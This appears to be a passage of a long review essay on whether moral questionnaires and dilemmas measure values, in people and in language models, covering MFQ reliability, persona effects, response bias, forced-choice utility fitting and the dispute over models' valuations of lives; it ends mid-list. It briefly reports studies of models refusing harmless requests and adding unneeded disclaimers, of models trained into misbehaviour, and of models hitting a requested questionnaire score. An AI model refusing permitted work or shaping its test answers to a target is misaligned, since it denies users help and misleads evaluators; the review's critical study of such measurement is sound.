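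Cognitive reflection, measured with puzzles that have tempting wrong answers, predicted choices more consistently than past trolley answers did. People who scored higher were more likely to be utilitarian with real money and less likely to make either kind of immoral choice. This may partly reflect attention, because a person could lose the utilitarian label by misreading just one of 15 pictures. People who are careful in one study tend to be careful in the next, which could link their trolley answers to their later choices even if they had no stable moral values. The link remained when Dickinson controlled for reflection scores, but a six-item test measures carefulness only roughly.

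Sadism, psychopathy and similar traits predicted more immoral choices in the hypothetical scenarios, but not when the choices were real. The mouse study had a similar result for psychopathy. The traits associated with a certain answer to an imaginary dilemma may therefore not be associated with the corresponding real choice, even if the answer itself partly predicts that choice. Dickinson describes the results with mice so far as mixed, citing a 2025 replication by Bostyn and others.

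### How much one act can show

Ruth's real choice, a single press of a button, is an imperfect measure of her values, just as the quiz is, and probably a worse one than her average over ten dilemmas. She may have misunderstood the instructions, panicked as the timer ran down or taken a dislike to the third volunteer.

When most people make the same choice, this also limits how strongly ratings can correlate with choices. Suppose the ratings in the mouse study had ranked students perfectly by their willingness to press, so that the lowest-scoring 16% refused and everyone else pressed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the correlation would still be only about .66, because a yes-or-no choice cannot reflect the differences among the 84% who pressed.

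Unreliability then lowers the correlation further, as the attenuation formula predicts, but averaging over more acts reduces this effect. If the true correlation is .50, the quiz has a reliability of .85 and a single act has one of .30, the observed correlation would be about .25 for one act and about .39 for the average of six. There could therefore be a fairly strong link between Ruth's answers and how she generally behaves even if prediction of one choice is "only very modest", but a researcher who has observed only one act can't tell whether there is.

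If the students' ratings did predict the imagined mouse choice better than the real one, unreliability alone cannot explain the difference either, because each choice was a single yes-or-no answer.

To measure conduct properly, researchers would have to watch the same people make several real decisions, just as they ask about several dilemmas. They couldn't simply repeat one decision with the same volunteers, because the shock experiment shows that participants may try to make up for an earlier shock. Each decision would need to put new volunteers at risk, and preferably involve a different kind of harm. Even then, participants might remember whom they had hurt the week before and try to compensate.

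## Moral questionnaires given to language models

People who retake a test may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, or try to make up for an earlier choice. A language model starts every new conversation from the same state, so a researcher can give it the MFQ hundreds of times without this problem. But it is harder to decide when two answers come from the same respondent to the same question.

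Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes three kinds of repetition. Researchers can send the identical prompt again to get a new sample from the same model. They can reword the item or change its layout. They can also change the technical settings or ask a later version of the model. A model's answers may be consistent under one kind and inconsistent under another.

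### Perfect reliability at zero temperature

To answer an item, a model calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word, a number or a piece of a word) and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. If the model assigns each possible rating a score z, the probability of rating n at temperature T is

p(n) = e^(z(n)/T) / sum of e^(z/T) over all ratings

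Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model responds to "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue" with "slightly disagree" 55% of the time and "slightly agree" 45% of the time. Lower temperatures exaggerate the small lead:

| Temperature | Chance of "slightly disagree" | Chance that two answers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 21% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At zero temperature the model's response stability is 100%, even though it is almost evenly split on chastity. Repeating the prompt is a bit like photocopying Ruth's answer sheet and counting the copy as a retest. Lin points out that answers can still vary at this setting because of rounding in the calculations and because providers sometimes update a model without saying so. But even identical answers would show only how the model responds to one exact string of text.

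A later version of a model may answer quite differently. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave the MFQ to 15 models, including two successive versions of DeepSeek's model. From V3 to V3.1, the average purity rating fell from 2.55 to 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 5, while the care rating barely changed (4.57 and 4.50). Whether the two versions are one respondent whose answers changed or two different respondents is partly a matter of definition, but either way it would not be safe to apply a label based on V3 to V3.1.

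### Rewording the items and reversing the options

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested how much small changes to the prompt affect models' answers. They gave 17 models the MFQ and two other questionnaires. One measures sexism with statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." The other measures symbolic racism, a form of prejudice in which people see Black Americans as violating values like hard work. The models answered one item at a time, at their default temperature, in five separate runs.

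The researchers then made three changes. They reworded every item, using drafts by GPT-5 that two people corrected. They listed the answer options in reverse order. They ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". For each change, they measured the share of answers that stayed exactly the same. The table shows some of the results. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, which are the values that training adjusts.

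| Model | MFQ, reworded | MFQ, options reversed | Sexism, options reversed | Racism, options reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62% | 62% | 86% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 123B | 55% | 69% | 79% | 90% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74% | 71% | 76% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 56% | 47% | 78% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65% | 45% | 19% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 40% | 27% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 62% | 47% | 54% | 0% |

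Across all 17 models, an average of 63% of MFQ answers stayed the same after the rewording and 58% after the options were reversed. People who answered identical MFQ statements a year apart repeated between 55% and 66% of their answers exactly, depending on the foundation. The models were therefore about as consistent after these trivial changes as people were after a year. Changing the punctuation altered fewer answers, and most models kept at least three quarters of theirs.

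The 0% for Gemma 3 1B is worse than guessing, since random answers would sometimes match by chance. A model produces this result if it always picks the option in the same position, regardless of its content. Its answers to the racism test would look perfectly stable if the options stayed in the same order.

Jung and colleagues call the models' consistency under rewording acceptable because most models fell within the range they found among 144 Americans who answered both versions. This standard was lenient. It excluded only extreme outliers, so a model could be less consistent than three quarters of the people and still pass. Exact match is a strict measure, though, because a move from "slightly agree" to "moderately agree" counts as a failure. At default temperatures, some answers would also have changed if the researchers had sent the same prompt twice, so the figures combine the effect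 of rewording with ordinary noise, as they do in framing experiments on people.

A model's ranking of the moral foundations may be steadier than its separate ratings. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) reports an experiment with small models in which the prompt ended with different Norwegian phrases, such as the words for "Answer:" or "Number:". The average ratings changed with the phrase. In the Norwegian model NorMistral, though, loyalty and authority kept their rank among the five foundations, and care and purity moved by about one place. When the researchers left out the phrase, the averages for all five foundations moved close together and the ranking no longer held.

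### One model answering as a hundred people

Costa and colleagues also had each model answer the MFQ in character. They used 100 short persona descriptions, such as a retired school principal or "a professional iOS developer who loathes excessive typecasting". Each model answered all 30 items ten times for each persona at a temperature of 0.1, which gave 30,000 answers per model.

From these answers they calculated two measures. The first, moral robustness, reflects how little the ratings vary when the persona and the question stay the same. The researchers took the standard deviation of the ten ratings for each combination, averaged these over all personas and questions, and inverted the result:

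robustness = 1 / (average standard deviation over repeats)

Moral susceptibility is how much the ratings vary between personas. For each question, each persona's ten ratings are averaged, which gives 100 averages. Susceptibility is the standard deviation of those averages, averaged over the 30 questions. If half the personas averaged 2 on every question and the other half averaged 4, susceptibility would be 1.

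| Model | Robustness | Average standard deviation over repeats | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 107.7 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.7 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 | 0.31 | 0.70 |

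The most robust model scored about 33 times as high as the least robust, but this ratio exaggerates the difference. In points on the rating scale, it is the difference between 0.01 and 0.31. The robustness score also depends on temperature, and grows without limit as temperature approaches zero. The ranking of the models is more informative than the size of the gaps, at least for the five OpenAI models that the researchers tested across a range of temperatures, because their ranking stayed the same throughout.

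Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 for GPT-4o Mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and was uncorrelated with robustness (r = −.03). Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever changed a rating when the prompt stayed the same, but a new persona changed its ratings about as much as it changed other models' ratings.

Nearly all the variation in robustness was between model families, so Costa and colleagues think robustness comes from post-training, the stage at which a developer turns a general text predictor into an assistant. They attribute susceptibility to the earlier stage, when the model learns from huge amounts of text, partly because they found no clear family pattern. This second inference is weaker, because family accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, a large share even though it was not statistically significant with only 15 models.

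Some personas changed the whole profile. The table below shows average ratings across all the models for three personas that the researchers picked because they caused large shifts: a traditionalist who thinks people should celebrate Christmas only in December, a hardcore fan of the football club Galatasaray, and a statistician wary of misreading data. The first column shows the averages for politically moderate Americans, converted to the same scale.

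| Foundation | Moderate Americans | Models, no persona | Traditionalist | Football fan | Statistician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.4 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Fairness | 3.4 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Loyalty | 2.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Authority | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Purity | 2.1 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A single sentence about Christmas more than doubled the purity rating. The sentence gave the models a description of a person, not a new argument for chastity, and they produced the answers such a person would plausibly give. In these conditions the questionnaire measures the values a model associates with the description, so a high retest correlation across personas would show only that this association is stable.

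We might still learn something about the model itself from the answers it gives without a persona, because post-training gives an assistant a default character, and people mostly encounter that character when they use it. But companies that build products on a model often instruct it to play a role, and the persona results suggest that a role can change the moral profile a great deal. A default score is therefore a poor guide to a model told to act as a football commentator or a debt collector.

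### Nineteen countries

Costa and colleagues did not compare the personas' answers with those of real people who fit the descriptions, so the profiles may be little more than stereotypes. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, Münker (2025) had six openly available models answer the MFQ-2 as people from 19 countries, 50 times per country, and compared the average answers with the human data that the questionnaire's designers had collected.

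People's answers differed clearly between countries, especially about authority, loyalty and purity. The models' answers differed less. Llama 3.1 8B stayed near the middle of the scale for every country, while Mistral 7B varied more but was consistently far from the human averages. Qwen 2.5 7B came closest to the human data overall, ahead of a version of Qwen ten times its size. The models matched the human data least well for Japan.

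Münker's distance figures are useful only for ranking, because some are above 4, which is impossible for an average difference between ratings from 1 to 5. The ranking does not clearly support Münker's conclusion that the models represent Western populations better. South Africa was the closest match, followed by Belgium and Nigeria, while Ireland was among the four worst and New Zealand was slightly worse than average.

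Münker also concludes that models often fail to distinguish between countries at all. This was true of Mistral 7B, whose answers differed significantly by country on only two of the 36 items, but not of both Qwen models and Mistral 123B, whose answers differed on at least 32. However, the answers these three models gave for a country often didn't match those of people there.

Other evidence suggests that models resemble one another more than people do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models answered one of Schwartz's values questionnaires, and their profiles correlated with each other at .85 to 1.0. The profiles of 47 people varied far more. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found that when models stood in for survey respondents in organisational psychology, their answers covered too narrow a range and were too consistent with one another. A model can therefore come close to a population's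 average and still be a bad substitute for the population, because much of what researchers want to know is how people differ.

### What the scores may measure instead

A questionnaire validated on people can be invalid for a language model, even if the model gives the same answers every time. The clearest sign is agreement with opposite statements, as in research cited by Lin in which models endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert".

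Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured this tendency in 56 models, including versions of Claude and GPT-5.4. They used a personality questionnaire with 300 items, about half of them worded in the opposite direction. "I worry about things" counts towards neuroticism, for example, and "I keep my cool" counts against it. If F is a respondent's average rating of the first kind of item, R the average of the second kind, and 3 the midpoint of the scale, then

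trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

A model that rates both the worry items and the calm items 4 gets a trait score of 3, the middle of the scale, and a bias of 1. A researcher who used only the worry items would score the model 4 and call it anxious, while one who used only the calm items would reverse the scoring, get 2, and call it relaxed.

Among 20,993 people, those who agreed with one kind of item tended to disagree with the other, with correlations from −.69 to −.82 across the five personality traits. Models that agreed more with one kind also tended to agree more with the other, with correlations from +.61 to +.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate from this that response bias accounts for 81% to 90% of the differences between models and 9% to 16% of the differences between people.

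These percentages depend on how much the models really differ. If developers all train their models towards much the same character, the models will differ little, and even a small bias will account for most of the variation in their scores. That may partly explain the percentages, but some models were not responding to the content of the items, and five of the 56 gave the same number for every item. The bias was smaller in the ten commercial models. In those models, it was about as large as the typical person's for agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large for openness and extraversion.

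Bias can also make a bad test look reliable. Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers had internal consistencies of .85 to .96 when nearly all the items in a test were scored in the same direction, but around zero when half were scored in each direction. They did not study moral questionnaires, but the MFQ and the MFQ-2 are the kind of test they warn about, because agreeing with an item always raises the score. A high internal consistency for a model's care score could therefore come from a general habit of agreeing.

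The MFQ profiles suggest that a habit of agreeing does not fully explain the models' answers. A model that merely agreed would get similar scores on all five foundations. GPT-4.1 Nano comes close to this, with averages between 3.1 and 4.0. The full-sized GPT-4.1 averaged 4.6 for fairness and 1.0 for purity, so the content of the items clearly affected its answers.

Those differences could reflect familiarity with the test. The MFQ is widely available online, as are articles about how liberals and conservatives answer it, and models learn from such text. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models on four questionnaires, including the MFQ. The models were very good at identifying which trait an item measures. When the researchers blanked out the key word of an item, the models supplied it 39% of the time on average,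 and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time. When given a target score, the newer models could also choose answers that missed it by only 0.1 or 0.2 points on average.

Some of this is weaker evidence of contamination than it seems. Anyone can guess that an item about compassion for the suffering measures care, even without having seen it. When the researchers gave models an item's number in the questionnaire and asked for its text, the average attempt was no closer to the original than a one-line description of the trait. GPT-5 came considerably closer, so memorisation seems to be a problem mainly in some of the stronger models. The MFQ was also less affected than the personality and values questionnaires. Models' ability to produce a chosen score on request does not show that they adjust their answers without being asked.

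A third problem is that questionnaire items that people answer in similar ways may not group together in models' answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews studies in which the groupings found in people fitted models' answers poorly, for both personality and values. One method, which analysed the values expressed in text that models wrote freely, largely recovered the structure that Schwartz had found in people, so the questionnaire format may partly explain the poor fit.

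In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models to look for groupings in their answers. One dimension accounted for 47% of the differences in scores, including scores on tests of empathy, mindfulness and personality. Models at one end were more likely to agree with statements about having feelings and bodily sensations, and less likely to agree with socially desirable ones. Models from the same company could be far apart. GPT-5.4 was near the middle, while GPT-5.4-Pro was at the extreme end where models claim little inner experience. The interpretation of the dimension as a tendency to claim inner experience is only partly established, since the content of the items explained 22% of the variation in how strongly they were linked to it.

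The same dimension could distort a moral score. Four of the six care items in the MFQ-2 are about what people should do or value, such as comforting others. The other two are about the respondent's own feelings, including "It pains me when I see someone ignoring the needs of another human being." Suppose one model gives 5 to all six items. Another gives 5 to the four about what people should do or value but 1 to the two about feelings, because its developer trained it not to claim feelings. The second model's care score is 3.7 instead of 5, although it endorses the same principles.

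Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance, which means a given score must reflect the same level of the same trait in both groups. Lin says researchers need evidence of it before comparing the average scores of people and models. Nobody has shown it for the MFQ, so we can't conclude from the ratings above that models care more about fairness than moderate Americans do.

Jung and colleagues found some of the same links between tests that exist in people. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores (r = .47), and models that put more weight on authority scored higher on a patronising form of sexism (r = .43). With only 17 models, though, the confidence interval for a correlation of .47 runs from about zero to .78. A general tendency to agree with questionnaire statements could also produce positive correlations like these.

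### If the score predicts behaviour anyway

A good reply to these objections is that a questionnaire can be useful without showing whether a model has values. An employer looking for the model that will give the least discriminatory housing advice could use questionnaire scores if they reliably identified that model, even if the scores came from memorised text. Jung and colleagues hold a version of this view, arguing that such tests are useful for models only when the results match what the models do.

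The researchers compared each questionnaire with a related task for 16 of the models. In the sexism task, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women with the same ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotyped words. In the racism task, users who said they were white or Black asked which neighbourhoods to move to, and the researchers compared how prosperous the recommended areas were. In the morality task, the models advised on everyday problems, such as whether to report a colleague who was doing poor work.

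The scores were at best weakly related to behaviour in the expected direction. On the sexism and racism tests, models with lower scores tended to behave worse. Within several model families, the larger versions scored lower on the racism test but made more unequal recommendations. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or race trigger safety training that a request for a letter does not.

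The tasks also have problems. One of the five word lists used to score the letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", a letter about a woman will seem to contain more stereotyped language than an otherwise identical letter about a man. Some of the advice problems are only loosely related to the questionnaire. In one, advice to confront a friend about her body odour counts as support for purity, while the MFQ asks about things like chastity. With only 16 models, a correlation has to reach about .50 to be statistically significant, so the tests could miss a moderate link. The housing task is the most convincing of the three, because the paired requests differed only in the user's race.

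Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the problem is the use of questions written for people. The new questionnaire covers habits that models have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. In 30 repetitions, 25 models gave very consistent answers, with alphas of at least .93. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' writing, their ratings had an average correlation of only .09 with the questionnaire scores.

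Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low figure. People's ratings of the models' caution were the most reliable, yet they correlated at −.14 with the models' own scores for caution. The only partial exception was wordiness, at .40, and even that figure was uncertain with 25 models. Contreras also replaced the statements with short scenarios about the same habits, and the resulting ranking of the models was unrelated to the original one.

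Questionnaires may still detect very large differences between models. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers gave the MFQ-2 to ordinary models and to versions of the same models that had been trained in a way that made them misbehave. The scores for care, proportionality and authority changed by several times their usual spread, while those for equality and purity barely changed on average. So the training that changed the models' conduct also changed some of their answers. But the two versions of each model differ much more than two assistants a company might be choosing between, and for that choice the evidence so far favours testing the models on the job itself.

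## Dilemmas and forced choices put to language models in different wordings

Questionnaires measure the general attitudes a model reports. Researchers have also described situations to models and asked them to choose between two options, which is closer to what people want when they ask a model for advice. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, did this with 28 models and 1,367 scenarios. In 687 scenarios, one option was clearly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of accelerating into them. The other 680 had no obvious answer, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life.

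The researchers asked about each scenario in six ways, using three templates with the two options in either order, and sampled several answers to each. They measured how uncertain a model's choice was by its entropy:

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the chance that the model picks the first of two actions. Entropy is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it is evenly split. The entropy of the average answer over all six forms has two parts:

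entropy of the average answer = average entropy within a form + disagreement between forms

Suppose two models answer a dilemma in six question forms. One is evenly split in every form, while the other always picks the first action in three forms and the second action in the other three. Both pick each action 50% of the time on average. The first model looks undecided because all of its uncertainty lies within the forms. The second model's uncertainty comes entirely from disagreement between forms, so a researcher who used only one form would think it had a firm view.

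Most models chose the sensible option in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear cases, partly because their answers depended on the form of the question. A few commercial models, including GPT-4 and two early versions of Claude, had clear preferences in ambiguous cases and largely agreed with one another. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers now commonly ask each question in several forms and average the answers.

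All six forms were still forced choices, allowing only the listed options. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, a multiple-choice quiz on political opinions. Most of these studies had forced models to pick one of the listed answers. Röttger and colleagues found that models gave substantively different answers when not forced. The answers also changed with the method of forcing and with paraphrasing, and changed again when the models could reply at length.

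### Yes and no, acting and not acting

A model may favour an option in a dilemma because of what the option involves or because of the word used to choose it. For example, "yes" means acting when the question is whether to report a colleague, but doing nothing when the question is whether to refrain from reporting the colleague. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people on this point in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*.

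Their first study compared GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were research participants. They were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the better overall outcome conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and they showed this preference for inaction, which psychologists call omission bias, more strongly than people did.

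The second study, with 490 people, found the omission bias again. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", while people did not, so the wording influenced these models' decisions even when the physical action stayed the same.

The two biases are easy to confuse. Suppose a model recommends acting 30% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 60% of the time when it means answering "no". The average is 45%, so the model leans only slightly towards inaction, but the wording changes its answer by 30 percentage points. A researcher who used only the "yes" wording would report a strong omission bias, and one who used only the "no" wording would report a mild preference for acting. The second study is therefore the better evidence that models favour inaction.

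A bias towards inaction can reflect a moral rule such as "First, do no harm", but a bias towards answering "no" does not, because someone who answers "no" both when asked whether to do something and when asked whether to refrain from doing it has not taken any position.

### The report about punctuation

The review *From Prompts to Constructs* opens with the claim that moral reasoning in some models was as sensitive to punctuation as to ethical principles. The claim comes from *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025), which re-examined earlier work by Takemoto. Takemoto gave models scenarios in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one group or another, and concluded that most models, like people, prefer to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

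Oh and Demberg first repeated the experiment on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, with 50,000 scenarios, and got almost identical results. They then changed the labels of the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", which often reversed the model's preferences. Swapping the labels between the two scenarios also made a notable difference. *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that turning the instruction "Respond with one word only." into a question did too. These changes are trivial, though most involve more than punctuation. Also, about a fifth of Llama's replies in the original experiment did not clearly choose either case.

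Oh and Demberg also found that the original scenarios were unbalanced. If the option that spares the young were "Case 1" in 60% of the scenarios, a model that always answered "Case 1" would spare the young 60% of the time and appear to value them more, even though it responded only to the label. When they balanced the scenarios, some of the models' apparent preferences disappeared.

When there was no real dilemma, the models still chose well, and changes to the prompt made little difference. But when a model has no strong preference, a small change, even in punctuation, can decide its answer, as it does for people who read trolley problems in different wordings or orders.

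### Fitting a utility model to forced choices

These results suggest that a model's choices between moral options may be largely arbitrary, but Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue otherwise in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two descriptions at a time and asked which implied state of the world they preferred, requiring the answer "A" or "B". They asked each question ten times in each order, because they expected order to matter, and averaged the results.

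They then fitted a model from the 1920s, due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It gives every outcome an average utility μ, which says how much the respondent values it, and a variance σ², which allows the value to fluctuate from one choice to the next. The chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If A's average utility is 1.0, B's is 0.5 and both variances are 0.5, the chance of choosing A is Φ(0.5), or 69%. The formula does the same job as the Bradley-Terry model of kidney choices, with a bell curve in place of a logistic one.

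Anyone can fit such a formula to any set of choices, so the important question is how well it fits. Mazeika and colleagues used three main tests of whether preferences are coherent:

- Completeness: does the model favour one outcome clearly, whichever order they come in?
- Transitivity: if the model prefers A to B and B to C, does it also prefer A to C?
- Prediction: do the fitted utilities predict choices that the researchers left out when fitting them?

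Models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge did better on all three. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

The NeurIPS version of Mazeika and colleagues' paper adds a comparison with random answers. Fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of the GPT-4o choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% of the random ones. The more frequent choice in each pair made up 90.3% of GPT-4o's answers on average, compared with 58.7% of random answers. The random figure is above 50% because twenty coin flips rarely split exactly ten to ten.

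These results show that GPT-4o's choices weren't meaningless noise, but not that it would make the same choices if the question took another form. A model could have a highly coherent ranking in one format and a different coherent ranking in another.

Mazeika and colleagues therefore also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, reworded the questions, relabelled the options and inserted the questions into long software tasks. In GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, the utilities from different versions correlated highly.

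This is good evidence that much of the ranking survives small changes. But the outcomes ranged from trivial gifts to a global catastrophe, so many closely ranked pairs could swap places without much effect on the correlation, and most moral dilemmas are choices between closely ranked options.

### When the order decides

Averaging over both orders removes the effect of order from the fitted utilities, but it also hides how large that effect is. If a model picks A 90% of the time when A comes first and 30% of the time when A comes second, the average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for A. The table compares this model with two others that have the same average.

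| A listed first | A listed second | Average | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 60 points |
| 100% | 20% | 60% | 80 points |

In all three rows, the utility model puts A ahead of B by 0.25 units of the combined noise, because Φ(0.25) is about 60%. In the first row, this is a fair description of what happens when somebody asks the question. In the second, anyone who asks in only one order will conclude, depending on the order, either that the language model strongly prefers A or that it fairly clearly prefers B.

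The formula can also separate the influence of position from that of the difference between the outcomes. In the second row, 90% corresponds to a lead of 1.28 for A, and 30% to a lead of −0.52. The midpoint of these leads, 0.38, measures the influence of the outcomes, and the distance from the midpoint to either lead, 0.90, measures the influence of position. Position therefore has more than twice as much influence on this choice as the difference between the outcomes.

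Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge order effects but interpret them as expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it always took the money, and with $1,000 it always took the car. GPT-4o seemed to choose "A" when it had no clear preference, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "B". Across many models, averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fit.

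The car example shows convincingly that order effects do not rule out real preferences, but it is weaker evidence that "always pick A" is a learned way of communicating indifference. A simple bias towards the letter A would also decide close choices and be outweighed by a big difference in value, and averaging would still improve the fit. Either way, a 60-point position effect means that the model's preference between the two options is weak compared with the bias.

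### The dispute over the value of lives

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* concerns lives in different countries. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes that saved various numbers of people from each country, and fitted a curve to each country's utilities:

utility of saving N people = a × ln N + b

They used these curves to calculate exchange rates, the numbers of lives at which two countries' outcomes have equal utility. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and described such results as evidence of deeply ingrained biases.

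An exchange rate of ten to one can reflect a weak preference. If the two curves have the same slope, the model favours Japanese over American lives as strongly as it favours saving ten people over saving one from the same country. If it would choose to save the ten only 60% of the time, it would also favour the Japanese person over the American only 60% of the time. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how strongly the model prefers saving more people. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeats the fitting procedure with both orders, at least checks whether utility rises with the number of people saved.

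Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that models' apparent cultural values depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered and gave them to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. When they reversed the list of answers, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number, all the models changed some of their answers. The average shift was often larger than the standard deviation of the differences between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

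In a second experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six dimensions, as did asking for a rating of each letter instead of a comparison. The published sizes of these effects are hard to interpret, because the formula multiplies each group's average by its share of the sample before subtracting. If one group is larger, the groups can appear to differ even when their averages are equal.

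Khan and colleagues directly addressed *Utility Engineering* by asking GPT-4o to compare the lives of people in 11 countries. They presented every pair of countries in both orders, three times each. When the question had a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had a fifth option, "No preference", in the middle, GPT-4o chose it every time.

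This is a serious objection to the claim that GPT-4o values some people's lives ten times as much as others'. If someone said that two strangers' lives mattered equally and was then forced to choose one, we would not take the choice as proof that they had lied, or expect them to sacrifice ten people of one nationality to save one of another.

But the test doesn't show that the forced answers were random. If GPT-4o had simply favoured one letter or one end of the scale, averaging over both directions would have given every country about the same score. The countries' scores differed, although with three repetitions some of the differences could be due to chance. The countries' names probably affected the answers, perhaps through associations too weak to matter when the model can decline to choose.

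Mazeika and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They wrote that the same model might deny any preference if asked outright, and that only a large number of choices would reveal the bias. On this view, "No preference" is an answer the model learned in training, and the forced choices reveal its underlying preferences. People, too, may deny prejudices that affect their decisions. But the forced choices are also answers to a question, and nothing in the data shows that they are closer than "No preference" to what the model would do with lives at stake.

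The forced choice is also ambiguous. The model has to pick which state of the world it would prefer, without being told that the people in the other option will die. It could treat this as a choice between two pieces of news. Someone can prefer to hear that lives were saved in a country with worse hospitals without thinking that those lives are worth more.

Both papers test less than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the tests of transitivity and prediction or fit a utility model, and their re-analysis covers only one model and one topic. They acknowledge that stable preferences may exist in narrow cases. Mazeika and colleagues showed that forced choices follow a consistent ranking. The claim that this ranking is the model's value system needs evidence from other formats, and the results on the five-point scale are a counterexample.

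They do offer some evidence from one other format, open questions such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings to choose from, but much lower than the 92% for GPT-4o in the forced-choice format.

How researchers treat refusals can matter as much as the scale. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* counts an unusable reply as half a vote for each option. This sensibly avoids losing data, but it makes a model that refuses to rank human lives look the same as one that ranks them at random.

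### More than one ranking

In a utility model with a single ranking, the chance of choosing A over B is above 50% only if A has the higher average utility. A language model that fits this description and usually prefers A to B and B to C must therefore usually prefer A to C, which later researchers could test. Cycles can appear in the data only by chance, when a small sample happens to give the wrong majority.

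*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds greater inconsistency, including cycles in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Changes in order or wording could produce such cycles artificially, so the researchers also analysed each prompt and each order separately. The preferences remained significantly intransitive for every combination of model and dataset.

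One explanation is that a model switches between several rankings. Suppose that it uses each of these a third of the time:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

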